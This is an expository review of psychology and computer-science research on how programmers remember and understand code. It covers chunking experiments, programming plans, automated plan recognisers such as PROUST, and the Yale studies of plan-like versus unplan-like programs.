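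In a 1986 experiment, also summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, Barfield tried to separate the effects of line order and chunk order on recall. People at four levels of experience memorised code in its working order, with its lines shuffled, or with its chunks shuffled but each chunk left intact. A 1997 experiment repeated Chase and Simon's copying task with code and recorded people's glances at the original. Experts took in larger chunks than novices, and Barfield speculated that they first store the method a chunk uses and then its variable names.

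Norcio and Kerst (1983), in *Human memory organization for computer programs*, left programs in working order and looked for gaps in what people remembered. If people remember a program segment as a unit, someone who recalls one of its statements should usually recall the next, and should be more likely to stop between segments than within one. In the orders program, for example, a reader might remember all of lines 1 to 3 and nothing of the loop. Participants studied and recalled five Fortran programs. Norcio and Kerst compared recall at segment boundaries with recall inside segments and concluded that people organise programs by segment.

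Some participants studied programs with explanatory notes or indentation, but neither seemed to improve recall or strengthen the grouping. Perhaps the readers could find the segments without help. Shneiderman and Mayer's result with summary comments doesn't contradict this, because they had no group without comments.

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what happened during reading from what people wrote afterwards. Schmidt (1986), in *Effects of Experience and Comprehension on Reading Time and Memory*, also recorded how long participants (20, according to Sala and Gobet) spent on each line as they read a meaningful program one line at a time. The participants then wrote down what they remembered and, after another task, took a recognition test. Next they saw random statements for a fixed four seconds each and tried to recall those. Finally, they answered questions about the first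 program.

According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, people who had taken more computer science courses connected related statements more quickly when the program was meaningful. This is better evidence for chunking than recall scores alone, because guessing well afterwards can't shorten someone's reading time. But Schmidt's comparison between meaningful and random code is weakened because readers set their own pace for only one of them, so they may have had different amounts of time to study each.

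### A replication with Java

For *What's in a chunk?*, a thesis at Leiden University, Nicole de Groot repeated the first experiment by McKeithen and colleagues online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 67 participants saw 37 lines of a Java program, including an eight-line comment, in normal or scrambled order. They had 160 seconds to study the lines and four minutes to type what they remembered. They did this once, whereas the original experiment had five rounds.

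Neither experience nor the order of the lines made a significant difference, and there was no sign that order mattered more to experts. The thesis's abstract describes the effects as marginally significant, but none of the tests came close to the usual threshold.

This study is weak evidence against the earlier results, mainly because only four participants were beginners. Another 23 called themselves intermediates and 40 called themselves experts. Nobody supervised the participants, and a software fault lost the record of which version was shown to 13 of them, so de Groot had to infer it from their answers.

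The scoring could also have hidden an effect. A computer listed the different words in each answer and counted how many occurred in the original. Scrambling a program's lines doesn't change its vocabulary, so this score could miss the benefit of a sensible order. A second score counted pairs of neighbouring words, but many of these pairs survive scrambling because they lie within a single line. Misspelled words counted as wrong. De Groot also read some of the answers and noticed that people who saw the scrambled version sometimes wrote its parts in roughly the right order, as Adelson's experts had done.

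### Remembering lines or rebuilding them

An expert who writes down a line correctly may have inferred it rather than remembered it, as McKeithen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows that BEGIN goes with END may look for END while reading, or may assume it was there and supply it during recall. In a 1995 study by Schömann, summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, advanced programmers reconstructed programs instead of relying on the code they had learned.

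A reader who remembers only that the orders program calculates an average over all clients could write lines 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 without remembering any of them. The names would have to match, but `total` is easy to guess. A high score would show that the reader knows programming, but not that they had stored those lines as a chunk.

Guessing can't explain everything the experts recalled. The first loop in the program used by McKeithen and colleagues ran to `TRIALS + 1`, one more than the number of trials. Someone who was guessing would probably have left out the `+ 1`, but all three experts who saw the normal version wrote the line exactly. They had read the program five times by then, though, so they could have learned such details separately and combined them with a general idea of the loop.

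Scoring by exact wording makes the problem worse. It gives credit for a lucky guess at a common line but none to a reader who remembers `total = total + order` as `total = order + total`. In the Leiden experiment, one participant wrote the Java program in C#, and the computer marked most of the answer wrong. Errors that preserve meaning suggest that people remember what lines do and then reconstruct the wording. A programmer who remembers the purpose and rewrites the code is using something closer to a schema than to a chess chunk, which in Chase and Simon's account lets a player recall particular pieces on particular squares.

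Other tests give more weight to meaning. In a later experiment by Vessey, summarised in the *Extended Online Appendix*, people studied a program and then wrote one that would produce the same output. Experts still did better, so their advantage does not depend on recalling exact wording. But the experts' knowledge varied widely, whereas experts in the keyword experiment had organised the words in similar ways.

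In 1998, Wong, Cheung and Chen showed people altered versions of programs they had already studied. Some changes affected the meaning and others only the surface. Experts were more likely than others to rely on meaning. In a recognition test like this, people have less room to reconstruct the code from memory, because it is in front of them. Researchers on programming plans took another approach and tested what people recalled of programs that broke the usual patterns.

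### The small advantage on random material

Later chess research corrected the result that had inspired the programming experiments. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* reviewed experiments in which players saw random boards for three to ten seconds. Strong players generally remembered these boards better than weak players, but their relative advantage was much smaller than with real positions.

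Chunking can explain why experts recall random chess positions slightly better than novices. Even on random boards, a few familiar groups of pieces occur by chance, and players who know more patterns notice more of them. Computer simulations of chunking had predicted a small advantage. It is harder to explain with theories in which experts rely only on large schemas or take in a position as a whole, because random placement destroys the large patterns and the overall organisation.

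Sala and Gobet then looked for the same advantage in other fields. They combined 28 groups of participants from 24 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall of random material. The correlation fell to 0.29 when they adjusted for small studies with weak results that may have gone unpublished. For programming, the correlation was 0.36, based on six groups. In a larger set that included studies without full data, experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments.

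Shneiderman's figures fit this pattern, since his most experienced group remembered 6.4 shuffled lines and his beginners 4.1. He thought experienced people remembered each Fortran statement as a unit, while beginners had to remember its separate symbols. Shuffling the lines leaves each statement intact.

For programming, however, other explanations remain possible. Sala and Gobet say their prediction applies mainly when people see the material for less than eight to ten seconds, before they can store new chunks in long-term memory. Several of the programming studies gave people minutes (ten in one study), which is long enough to memorise new groups or put the program back in order. Sala and Gobet also count Adelson's experiment as a test with random material, although her experts organised the lines by their function in a program.

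The long study times also weaken the comparison with Miller's limit. Shneiderman noted that people remembered about five or six shuffled lines, within Miller's range of seven plus or minus two. But his participants studied for three minutes and wrote for up to four. That is a long time to rely on short-term memory alone, so they had probably stored some of the lines in long-term memory.

Chess researchers had to revise their theory for a similar reason. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports that masters remember a position fairly well even when another task interferes, and can remember several boards shown one after another. A short-term store that holds only a few labels can't easily explain this. *Expert Chess Memory* therefore keeps chunks but adds templates, larger structures in long-term memory that help experts store and retrieve a position.

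### Recall and understanding

Shneiderman argued that recall measures comprehension, because people have to understand complex material before they can memorise it. His own results show that the two are only loosely related. People who had never studied Fortran remembered about seven lines of the working program, and in the follow-up, participants could raise their scores by repeating CONTINUE. Someone can also understand a program well but forget its wording.

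Schmidt's experiment is more useful here because the same people recalled the program and answered questions about it. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that the results support using recall to measure comprehension. In a larger 1990 study, Guerin and Matthews tested people's recall of programs and had them describe what the programs did and how they worked. Sala and Gobet count 104 participants in the part that used random material. Experts relied more than novices on the programs' functions.

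Remembering code may still be a fairly small part of programming skill. Bateson, Alexander and Murphy (1987) gave experts and novices separate tests of exact recall, general programming knowledge, and skill in writing methods and programs. They concluded that general knowledge was the main factor in expertise. McKeithen and colleagues cite earlier research in which more experienced people wrote programs faster, but did not debug, change or understand new ones any faster.

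### What the units might be

The lines that experts remember best could form several kinds of unit. The pair of loops in the ALGOL W program, for example, is a familiar form of syntax, a set of steps that the computer repeats, and a standard way to read in a table. A reader who knew any one of these would have an advantage in recalling the lines, and so would someone who had simply seen similar lines many times.

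The exchange of two values later in the program is a better test, because it takes three lines that have little use on their own. If experts had stored it as one chunk with exact wording, they should have recalled all three lines or none. Two of the three experts wrote the middle line correctly, but only one wrote the first line correctly, so at least one expert got the middle line right and the first wrong. Perhaps that person remembered the exchange but got a detail of the first line wrong, which exact scoring would count as a failure.

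A 2017 study by Ichinco and Kelleher, which de Groot summarises, also suggests that people remember the outline of code more easily than its details. Both everyday and occasional programmers concentrated on the words that show a program's overall control flow, but mostly only the everyday programmers remembered details such as how a loop counts. The outline could be a loop remembered simply as a loop, or a method for reaching a goal with its details still to fill in.

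## Programming plans: what they contain and how they combine

By "programming plan", researchers roughly mean a method with its details still to fill in. In Pennington's fuller definition, a plan has roles, constraints on what can fill them, and links that show how values and control pass between its parts. A stored number, an operation, a test or another plan can fill a role. Every plan achieves some goal, so a plan for counting can be one part of a plan for computing an average.

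### The parts of a plan

The counter plan is one of the simplest. The layout below adapts the notation in Johnson and Soloway's *PROUST* (1983), which describes a computer program that finds mistakes in students' code. A question mark precedes anything that a particular program has to supply.

```
COUNTER PLAN
    start:    ?count = 0                before a loop
    update:   ?count = ?count + 1       inside the loop
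```

In the orders program, `clients` fills the role of `?count`, line 1 is the start, and line 5 is the update. The constraints are that both steps use the same number, that the start comes before the loop, and that the update runs once for every item. The data link runs from the start to the first update, which adds one to the zero, and then from each update to the next. The control link is the loop that repeats the update.

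The plan does not specify the wording. A programmer could shorten line 5 to `clients += 1`, or write it in COBOL as `ADD 1 TO COUNT-CLIENTS`, and it would fill the same role. The plan also does not specify the order of the lines where the order makes no difference. Lines 1 to 3 of the orders program can come in any order, as can the three updates inside the loop and the two divisions at the end, which gives 72 arrangements of the same ten lines, all with the same results. Pennington treats plans as mainly a matter of data flow because much of a program's control flow is arbitrary.

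The running-total plan has the same shape as the counter.

```
RUNNING-TOTAL PLAN
    start:    ?total = 0                before a loop
    update:   ?total = ?total + ?item   inside the loop
```

A counter is a running total in which every item adds one, and the two are easy to confuse. In one place, Pennington assigns two statements of the original COBOL program to a counter plan, although they compute a running total by setting the order total to zero and adding each order to it.

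Johnson and Soloway classify both as variable plans because each produces a result that the program usually keeps in a variable. Control plans, such as the loop plan and the guarded division, regulate how other plans produce and use their data.

```
LOOP PLAN
    source:   ?items
    repeat:   for ?item in ?items
    body:     ?steps

GUARDED-DIVISION PLAN
    test:     if ?divisor > 0
    then:     ?result = ?amount / ?divisor
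    else:     report that there is no result
```

The loop plan fits on one line of Python, but it took three lines in the Pascal programs that Johnson and Soloway studied. Those programs read one number before the loop, tested each number against a special value that marked the end of the input, and read the next number at the bottom of the loop. So the language partly determines how far apart the pieces of a plan are.

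The orders program fails when nobody orders anything because it has no guarded division. Putting both divisions inside the test `if clients > 0` would protect line 9 but not line 10, where the divisor is `clients - inactive`. With two clients, both idle, the test would succeed and line 10 would still divide by zero. The guarded-division plan prevents this mistake because it requires the test and the division to use the same divisor.

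### The plans in the orders program

Pennington divides the COBOL version into plans for reading through the inputs, counting, summing and averaging. The table divides the Python version the same way. The middle columns give the role of each line in the three tallies, and the last two show which lines each average depends on.

| Line | Client count | Order total | Idle count | Average over all | Average over those who ordered |
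|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `clients = 0` | start | | | needed | needed |
| 2 `total = 0` | | start | | needed | needed |
| 3 `inactive = 0` | | | start | | needed |
| 4 `for order in orders:` | loop | loop | loop | needed | needed |
| 5 `clients = clients + 1` | update | | | needed | needed |
| 6 `total = total + order` | | update | | needed | needed |
| 7 `if order == 0:` | | | test | | needed |
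| 8 `inactive = inactive + 1` | | | update | | needed |
| 9 `average_all = ...` | | | | divide | |
| 10 `average_active = ...` | | | | | subtract, divide |

None of the three tallies is written on consecutive lines. The idle count is a guarded counter, meaning that its update runs only when a test succeeds, and its code stretches from line 3 to line 8. The average over clients who ordered something uses every line except line 9 and shares five of them with the other average.

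The programmer could also have computed the second average by counting the clients who ordered something, without the subtraction. Johnson and Soloway found the same sort of choice in students' programs. Some students counted all the days with a valid rainfall reading, while others counted the dry days and the rainy days separately and added the two counts. A goal therefore doesn't determine which plans a program will contain.

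### How plans combine

The same plans are much easier to see in a longer version of the program.

```
clients = 0
for order in orders:
    clients = clients + 1

total = 0
for order in orders:
    total = total + order

inactive = 0
for order in orders:
    if order == 0:
        inactive = inactive + 1

average_all = total / clients
average_active = total / (clients - inactive)
```

Here each tally has its own block, and the blocks run in sequence. Lane and VanLehn, in *Teaching the Tacit Knowledge of Programming to Novices with Natural Language Tutoring*, describe a teaching tool called GPCeditor in which students first chose their plans and then joined them with operations such as "abut" and "nest". Abutting puts one plan after another, as with the three blocks, while nesting puts one plan inside part of another, as with the update of the idle count, which is inside a test within a loop.

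The orders program departs from this layout by interleaving the tallies. The three lines that start a tally are together, as are the three that update one. Each line still belongs to a single tally, but it is further from the line it works with.

The program also merges plans by using one loop, on line 4, in place of three. This saves two lines and two passes through the list, but a change to the loop can now affect every tally. If a programmer changed it to skip clients who ordered nothing, then with orders of 4, 0 and 8, the total would still be 12 and the second average would still be 6. But the program would count only two clients, so the average over all clients would rise from 4 to 6.

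Two plans can merge further when they share a variable. In Pennington's table-sorting program, for example, one variable is a counter and also keeps track of the current position. A reader who recognises the counter can already explain every line that changes the variable, so they have no obvious reason to look for a second plan.

Merging plans is also hard for people writing programs. Lane and VanLehn distinguish finding the right goals and plans from fitting the plans together. They cite a 1985 study in which Spohrer and Soloway attributed about 65% of students' bugs to errors in merging plans. Spohrer and Soloway left out 25 of about 160 programs because the students who wrote them added plans one at a time, so the figure describes students who tried to write all the plans at once.

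### A machine's clichés and a programmer's plans

The idea of a plan came to psychology partly from engineering. In *Understanding LISP Programs*, Rich and Shrobe (1974) proposed a tool that would relate a programmer's code, comments and intentions to a store of knowledge about programming techniques. They intended the first version to answer questions about simple LISP programs and find bugs in them. The project, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became known as the Programmer's Apprentice. Rich's *Overview of the Programmer's Apprentice* describes the apprentice as a junior partner and critic that would keep track of details while a person did the difficult parts of the design.

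The MIT group called standard techniques clichés. A cliché could be a method, such as a binary search, or a way of arranging data, such as a hash table, which computes where to store an item from the item itself. *Automated Program Recognition by Graph Parsing* (Wills, 1992) explains why an assistant would need to know clichés. Engineers discuss replacing an ordered list with a hash table to gain speed, and an assistant that could handle only single statements would be no use to them because they take the properties of both structures for granted.

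Charles Rich, Howard Shrobe and Richard Waters represented clichés in the Plan Calculus, a notation that shows operations and the data and control links between them. *Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again*, a retrospective on the project, counts this notation among the project's main achievements because a cliché's links describe it better than a source code template does.

At Yale, Elliot Soloway, Kate Ehrlich and Bonar argued that plans are part of what programmers know. In *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) describe plans as stereotyped chunks of knowledge that experts often use without being aware of it. Asking programmers whether they use a running-total plan would therefore reveal little, and Soloway and Ehrlich instead ran experiments in which people filled in a missing line of code. They described their approach as similar in spirit to Rich and Waters's, and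 they thanked Rich for helping to develop the test programs. According to Pennington, the MIT group based its plans on its own intuitions about programming, while the Yale theory had a stronger psychological motivation.

The MIT group also had psychological aims. In *KBEmacs*, Waters presents the project as a way to study human problem solving and try to duplicate it, and in *The Programmer's Apprentice Project*, Rich and Waters (1987) seek a theory of how expert programmers work. But Wills wanted only to reproduce the result of human recognition, by whatever process worked on a computer. If such a system succeeds, plans are a workable way to describe code, but only experiments with people can show whether programmers use plans themselves.

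### Finding plans automatically

A plan recogniser is a program that reports which plans a piece of code contains. Most begin by converting the code into a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an operation, such as an addition or a test. Some arrows show where each operation's inputs come from, and other arrows or labels record the conditions under which it runs. For the client count, one arrow leads from the zero on line 1 to the addition on line 5, and another from that addition to the division on line 9.

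The conversion discards much of what a person sees. Renaming `total` as `x` or swapping lines 5 and 6 does not change the graph. Distance on the page is also lost, so lines 1 and 5 become neighbours. Wills (1989), in *Determining the Limits of Automated Program Recognition*, chose a graph partly because the pieces of a cliché are often close together in a graph even when they are far apart in the text.

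The recogniser then compares the graph with a library of plans. *Applying Plan Recognition Algorithms To Program Understanding* (Quilici, Yang and Woods, 1998) treats this comparison as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means choosing values for several unknowns so that a set of conditions holds. The unknowns are the roles of a plan, and the possible values are the statements of the program.

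The counter plan shows how this works on the orders program. Lines 1, 2 and 3 all set a variable to zero, so any of them could be the start. Lines 5 and 8 both add one, so either could be the update, which makes six possible pairs. Both steps have to use the same variable, which leaves two pairs, lines 1 and 5 and lines 3 and 8. The update of a plain counter also has to run on every pass through the loop, so only lines 1 and 5 fit. Lines 3 and 8 fit the guarded counter instead, once the recogniser has found the test on line 7.

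The recogniser can then use the tallies it has found as the count and the sum in a larger plan for an average. Quilici and colleagues arrange their library in layers for this purpose. The bottom layer holds plans made only of statements, and each higher layer can also use plans from the layers below it. Line 9 fits the plan for an average, but line 10, with its subtraction, would need another plan in the library.

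If no larger plan in the library fits the code, a recogniser should report only the smaller plans it has found. Quilici and colleagues show what can go wrong using Kautz and Allen's general method for inferring people's plans from their actions. A person may not have finished acting, so the method allows for steps that have yet to occur, and it selects the explanation with the fewest overall goals. Given a short program that counts and adds up its inputs, it identifies a plan to store the inputs in an array (a numbered list of values) and then add up the array. The program contains no array, but the method selects this plan because a single goal covers everything observed so far and the missing steps might still appear. A program's text is already complete, so Quilici and colleagues accept a plan only if all its parts are there.

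### Parsing a program like a sentence

Wills used a different matching method, modelled on grammar. A rule of English grammar allows a noun phrase to consist of an article and a noun, and a parser can apply such rules in reverse to work out a sentence's structure. In Wills's system, a rule allows one abstract operation to consist of several simpler ones. For example, a program can test whether an item belongs to a set by looking it up in a hash table, and the lookup can consist of computing a position and searching the short list stored there.

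In one demonstration, a system analyzed nine lines of uncommented LISP. It worked upward from the individual operations, identifying first a search through an ordered list, then a hash table, and finally a test of whether an item belonged to a set. The result was a tree, like the diagram of a sentence, with the program's purpose at the top and the operations at the bottom.

Parsing programs raises problems that rarely arise in parsing sentences. Programmers can write the same steps in many ways, and they can achieve the same goal with quite different steps. They merge plans to save time, so the parser has to let one operation belong to more than one cliché. They also write code that matches nothing in the library. Wills's parser handled such code by leaving out each part of the graph in turn and trying to parse the rest, but in the worst case this takes exponentially longer as the program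 grows.

In 1989, Wills reported that existing recognisers worked only on programs of tens of lines, and proposed to try programs of a few thousand. Wills's 1992 thesis tested a later system, GRASPR, on two medium-sized simulators that other people had written for real use. Its library combined clichés from simulation with general-purpose ones, and Wills concluded that the approach was feasible and useful. Recognising some clichés still required human help. For example, if a programmer notices that two values are always equal and uses one in place of the other, this can remove a data link that the cliché requires, but a person can put it back.

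Other information isn't in the code at all. Wills gives the reasons for design decisions as an example. A recogniser might find both averages in the orders program, but no graph of the program could show why the firm wants to leave out its idle clients.

### Starting from the problem

PROUST avoided part of this difficulty by starting with a description of what the program was supposed to do. Johnson and Soloway built it for a single exercise, the Rainfall Problem. Students had to write a Pascal program that read daily rainfall until someone typed 99999, rejected negative amounts, and printed the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, and the average and maximum rainfall.

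PROUST keeps a list of the goals in the exercise. It takes one goal, such as counting the valid days, retrieves a plan for it and looks for each part of the plan in the student's code. Often the code almost matches the plan. One correct program contained code equivalent to this fragment.

```
if rain == 0:
    valid = valid + 1
else:
    valid = valid + 1
    rainy = rainy + 1
```

The counter plan requires one update that runs for every valid day, but here there are two, each of which runs for only some of those days. PROUST has 15 rules for explaining such differences. When every branch of a test contains the same update, one of these rules combines the copies into a single update outside the test, so that the code matches the plan.

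Another student's program was the same except that the second `valid = valid + 1` was missing, so it divided the total rainfall by the number of dry days. The mistake has at least two explanations. The student may have meant to count every valid day and left out one copy of the update. Or they may have meant to count dry and rainy days separately and add the counts, but forgot the addition and used `valid` for both the dry days and the total. PROUST's rules treat giving one variable two contradictory meanings as a very serious error, so they favour the first explanation, which requires only a slip.

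A familiar line can have an unexpected role. In another example, a student read a number into `New`, then wrote the equivalent of `New = New + 1` inside the loop, where the program needed to read its next input. The line looks like a counter update, but Johnson and Soloway infer that the student expected it to read the next input. The student may have reasoned that because adding one to a counter gives the next whole number, adding one to an input gives the next input. In Johnson and Soloway's view, a bug is a mismatch between the code and what someone intended, so studying the code alone will not always reveal it. Their earlier system, MENO, searched for typical bugs without regard to context, and they say it failed miserably.

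Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on 206 students' programs, using each student's first version without syntax errors. It produced complete reports on 137 (67%) and reported nothing on the others, because they thought that no advice was better than bad advice. The 137 programs contained 444 bugs, and PROUST identified 419 (94%) of them. It also reported 32 bugs that did not exist, about one in 14 of all the bugs it reported.

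These are good results for 1983, but they depend on knowing the exercise in advance, and the programs were only about a page long. Johnson and Soloway thought they could raise the share of programs covered to 80%. They expected lasting trouble with rare bugs, plans missing from the library, and programs whose meaning could be settled only by talking to the student.

### The cost of a search

A recogniser that tried every combination of statements would be impractically slow. If a program has *S* statements and a plan has *A* parts, the number of combinations is about *S* to the power *A*. For a plan with ten parts and a program of 1,000 statements, that is 10³⁰. The worst case may be rare, though, because most combinations break some constraint early.

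Quilici and colleagues measured the computation needed in practice by searching C programs for one plan at a time. In artificial programs, the number of constraints checked rose from about 5,000 for 1,000 lines to 65,000 for 5,000 lines. The count rose even faster in real code, although they had expected real code to be easier because its data links would rule out more candidates. When they used the data links to discard impossible candidates before the search, finding every instance of one plan in 10,000 lines took less than 90 seconds on a workstation of the time.

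In *New Experiments With A Constraint-Based Approach To Program Plan Matching*, Quilici, Woods and Zhang improved the search again by following data links from each statement already matched. For a plan that averages an array, the number of checks now grew roughly in proportion to the length of the program, at about one for every three or four lines. Larger plans still required many more checks, with the number rising about sixteenfold when a plan of 18 parts replaced one of nine.

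Very small plans had also been hard to find. Quilici and colleagues searched separately for one step of the averaging plan, the step that adds one, because dividing a large plan into smaller ones ought to make the search easier. Before the search followed data links, finding this step alone took more work than finding the whole plan, because programs are full of additions and assignments and the search compared nearly all of them with one another. Once the search followed the links, finding the step took little work.

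The researchers made the "real" programs in these experiments by copying the main part of one statistical function as many times as they needed. This kept the mix of statements constant while the length changed, but a genuine program of 10,000 lines would contain far more variety. They also didn't search for a whole library of plans in one program, so the 90 seconds is the time taken to search for one plan, and a full analysis could need hundreds of plans.

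### How many plans a library needs

Pennington estimated that there are hundreds of programming plans, maybe thousands. The example library that Quilici and colleagues use to explain their method suggests why. It has 25 entries, counting individual actions as well as plans, and covers three fragments of C totaling 17 lines. The fragments only read numbers, count them or add them up, and print the result. Many entries could be reused for other code, so the library wouldn't keep growing at that rate, but Quilici and colleagues conclude that modules of 10,000 lines would require a far more complex library.

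People have to build these libraries, which is slow. Wills translated the 1989 library into grammar rules by hand. Quilici and colleagues proposed a tool that would let a programmer highlight a piece of code, mark it as an example of a plan and then remove the details that didn't matter. They left open whether this would make a large library practical to build.

A bigger library also brings more ambiguity. Johnson and Soloway had to add many plans that no expert would use, because students used them, and each one gave PROUST another possible explanation to consider. In the small example library, a single statement that sets a number to zero has five explanations. It could start a count, a sum or an array index, and the last two can each belong to more than one larger plan.

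*Towards a Programmers Apprentice Again* credits the MIT project with demonstrating that programmers often build routine software by combining common clichés, though "often" and "routine" are vague. PROUST's figures are more specific. Even with a library made for a single beginners' exercise, PROUST couldn't fully explain a third of the programs. Some of those programs may have combined familiar plans in ways that PROUST couldn't untangle, so that third doesn't measure how much code lies outside all plans.

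High coverage would also be weaker evidence for plans than it seems, because a library's builder can add a plan for each pattern the recogniser misses. Coverage then rises whether or not programmers think in those patterns. Building recognisers did force researchers to state exactly what a plan contains, which looser versions of schema theory did not require. Once a plan is written out, an experimenter can change one part of it without breaking the program and see whether readers have more trouble.

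## Rules of programming discourse and the experiments that broke them

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Yale. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers know both plans and rules of programming discourse, which are the conventions for combining plans into a program. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, compares these rules to the rules of conversation. Someone who asks the way to the station assumes that every turning in the answer matters, and an experienced reader assumes much the same about every line of a program.

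### Six conventions

Davies quotes four of the rules, which concern names, unused code, impossible tests and the choice between `if` and `while`. The earlier Yale papers use two more, about how a variable is initialized and code that does two jobs. Each fragment below works but breaks one of these six rules.

A variable's name should reflect its function. This fragment stores the largest order under the name `smallest`.

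```
smallest = 0
for order in orders:
    if order > smallest: smallest = order
```

A program should not contain code that it doesn't use. Here `sum` adds up the whole list, and its result replaces the zero before anything can use it.

```
total = 0
total = sum(orders)
```

If a program tests for a condition, the condition should be able to occur. In the next fragment, `len` counts the items in a list, so the result can't be negative and the warning never appears.

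```
clients = len(orders)
if clients < 0:
    print("Something is wrong")
```

A variable's initialization should match how the program updates it. A reader who sees `order = 0` expects the program to calculate the later values, as it does for a counter. In this fragment, `next_order()` instead fetches each value from outside the program.

```
order = 0
while orders_remain():
    order = next_order()
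```

Code should not do a second job that the reader can't easily see. Suppose the list ends with an extra item that marks where the orders stop. The `-1` below sets the starting count and also makes up for counting the marker.

```
clients = -1
for item in orders_and_marker:
    clients = clients + 1
```

Finally, an `if` suits an action that can happen only once, and a `while` suits one that may need to repeat. After one pass through the loop below, the order equals the limit, so the loop never repeats and an `if` would have the same effect.

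```
while order > limit:
    order = limit
```

Programming courses teach several of these conventions. James Madison University's *Programming Style Guidelines* tell students to choose meaningful names, remove unused variables and use each variable for only one purpose. The University of Washington's *Structuring loops* forbids loops that never run or always run exactly once.

None of the six conventions affects how a computer runs a program. The language definition determines what each statement does, and it allows a loop that runs only once. Someone who knows only the language can trace any of these fragments correctly. The conventions give extra information only to a reader who expects the writer to follow them. For example, Soloway and Ehrlich argued in 1982 that an experienced reader who sees a test for negative numbers will infer that negative numbers can occur, because otherwise the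 writer would have no reason to test for them.

Experimenters can separate knowledge of conventions from knowledge of the language by writing two working versions of a program, one that follows typical plans and conventions (plan-like) and one that breaks them (unplan-like). If experienced readers have more trouble with the unplan-like version, the language is probably not the cause, since they know it well enough to read the plan-like one.

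### Filling in the missing line

In the first of the two 1984 studies, novice and advanced programmers read short Pascal programs with a line missing and wrote the line they thought best completed each one. They did not know what the programs were for. The method came from research on how readers use their knowledge of ordinary events to fill in what a story leaves out.

Davies prints one of the pairs of programs that Soloway and Ehrlich used. Both programs read ten letters and keep one. The outline below shows the unplan-like version, with a question mark in place of the comparison.

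```
least_letter = "a"
repeat 10 times
    read letter
    if letter ? least_letter
        least_letter = letter
print least_letter
```

The name suggests that the program looks for the letter nearest the start of the alphabet, so an experienced reader will want to write `<`. But no letter comes before "a", so the test would never succeed and the program would print "a" whatever the input. With `>`, the program works and finds the letter nearest the end of the alphabet. Given d, b and k, it prints k. The plan-like version starts from "z" and uses `<`, so it prints b, and its variable's name is accurate. (The caption in Davies has the two versions the wrong way round.)

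A reader who doesn't expect names to be accurate has less reason to make this mistake. Soloway and Ehrlich therefore predicted that unplan-like versions would hurt advanced programmers more than novices, who know fewer plans and conventions.

The results matched the prediction. Across all the programs, advanced programmers gave the correct line 61% of the time and novices 48%. The advanced group did significantly better than the novices on the plan-like programs but fell to the novices' level on the unplan-like ones. The interaction between expertise and version was statistically significant.

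The advanced programmers' mistakes were also consistent with their relying on plans. According to Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge*, experts tended to complete the unplan-like programs with the line that would have been right in a plan-like one. Most other sources of difficulty would have produced a variety of wrong answers rather than this particular one.

### A count that starts at minus one

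An earlier Yale experiment shows more clearly how strong such expectations can be. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested people who had reached at least the end of their second semester of programming. Each person saw one of two programs for averaging a series of numbers. The number 99999 marked the end of the input and was not meant to be included in the average.

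Soloway and colleagues' Alpha program uses a test to keep 99999 out of the calculation. Its outline follows, with a question mark in place of the missing line.

```
total = 0
?
repeat
    read number
    if number is not 99999
        total = total + number
        count = count + 1
until number is 99999
average = total / count
```

Beta has no such test. It lets 99999 into the total and makes up for it in advance.

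```
total = -99999
?
repeat
    read number
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
until number is 99999
average = total / count
```

Suppose the input is 4, 8 and 99999. Alpha adds 4 and 8 to get 12, and with `count = 0` as the missing line, it divides by 2 to get 6. Beta starts its total at −99999 and adds all three numbers, so it also gets 12. But it adds one to the count three times, so the count has to start at −1 to end at 2. If a reader fills in the usual `count = 0`, Beta divides 12 by 3 and gets 4.

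Of the 47 people who saw Alpha, 37 gave the right line. Of the 44 who saw Beta, only three did. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the counts in its table reproduce its test statistic.)

People who completed Alpha correctly took 2.3 minutes on average, and the 41 who got Beta wrong took 2.4 minutes, so the strange starting value of −99999, directly above the blank, did not slow most readers down much. The three people who got Beta right took about four minutes. Soloway and colleagues concluded that experienced programmers need longer to understand unplan-like programs correctly. The interaction was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on the times of those three people.

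Standard measures of complexity would have predicted the opposite result, since Beta has fewer lines and less nesting than Alpha. It also has a lower Halstead volume, a measure of program size that depends on how many symbols a program contains and how many of them are different:

*V* = *N* × log₂ *n*,

where *N* is the total number of operators and operands and *n* is the number of distinct ones. Changing the name `total` to `smallest` throughout a program leaves both numbers as they were, so the formula can't register a misleading name.

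Davies describes another Yale comparison from 1983, in which Soloway, Ehrlich and Black analysed three versions of a program using Halstead's volume, a method borrowed from research on prose, and an analysis of plans. Only the plan analysis distinguished the plan-like version from the others. This is weaker support for plans than Davies suggests, because the other two versions broke rules of discourse and an analysis that checks for broken rules was almost certain to pick them out. The three researchers also admitted that they did not know how to turn the plan analysis into a number.

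### When two conventions conflict

Soloway and Ehrlich's 1982 experiment had a less clear-cut result. Their program was meant to print ten square roots, but the line assigning a value to `num` was missing.

```
repeat 10 times
    ?
    if num < 0: num = -num
    print the square root of num
```

The test on the third line prevents the program from taking the square root of a negative number. An experienced reader should infer from it that `num` can be negative and therefore comes from the user, so the missing line should be `read num`. A calculation such as `num = num + 1` would make the test pointless.

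A second version had one more line, `num = 0`, before the loop. A variable that starts at a fixed value usually changes by calculation, so the new line suggests `num = num + 1`. The test still suggests `read num`. Soloway and Ehrlich expected novices to follow the new line, because they would know more about starting and updating a variable than about guarding against bad input. They expected more advanced programmers to give priority to the test.

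As predicted, novices chose to read in the number significantly less often when the program contained `num = 0`, while the extra line made no significant difference to the advanced group's choices. Novices took about the same time on both versions. The advanced programmers were faster than the novices on the version without the line but slower on the version with it, as if they had noticed a conflict that the novices missed.

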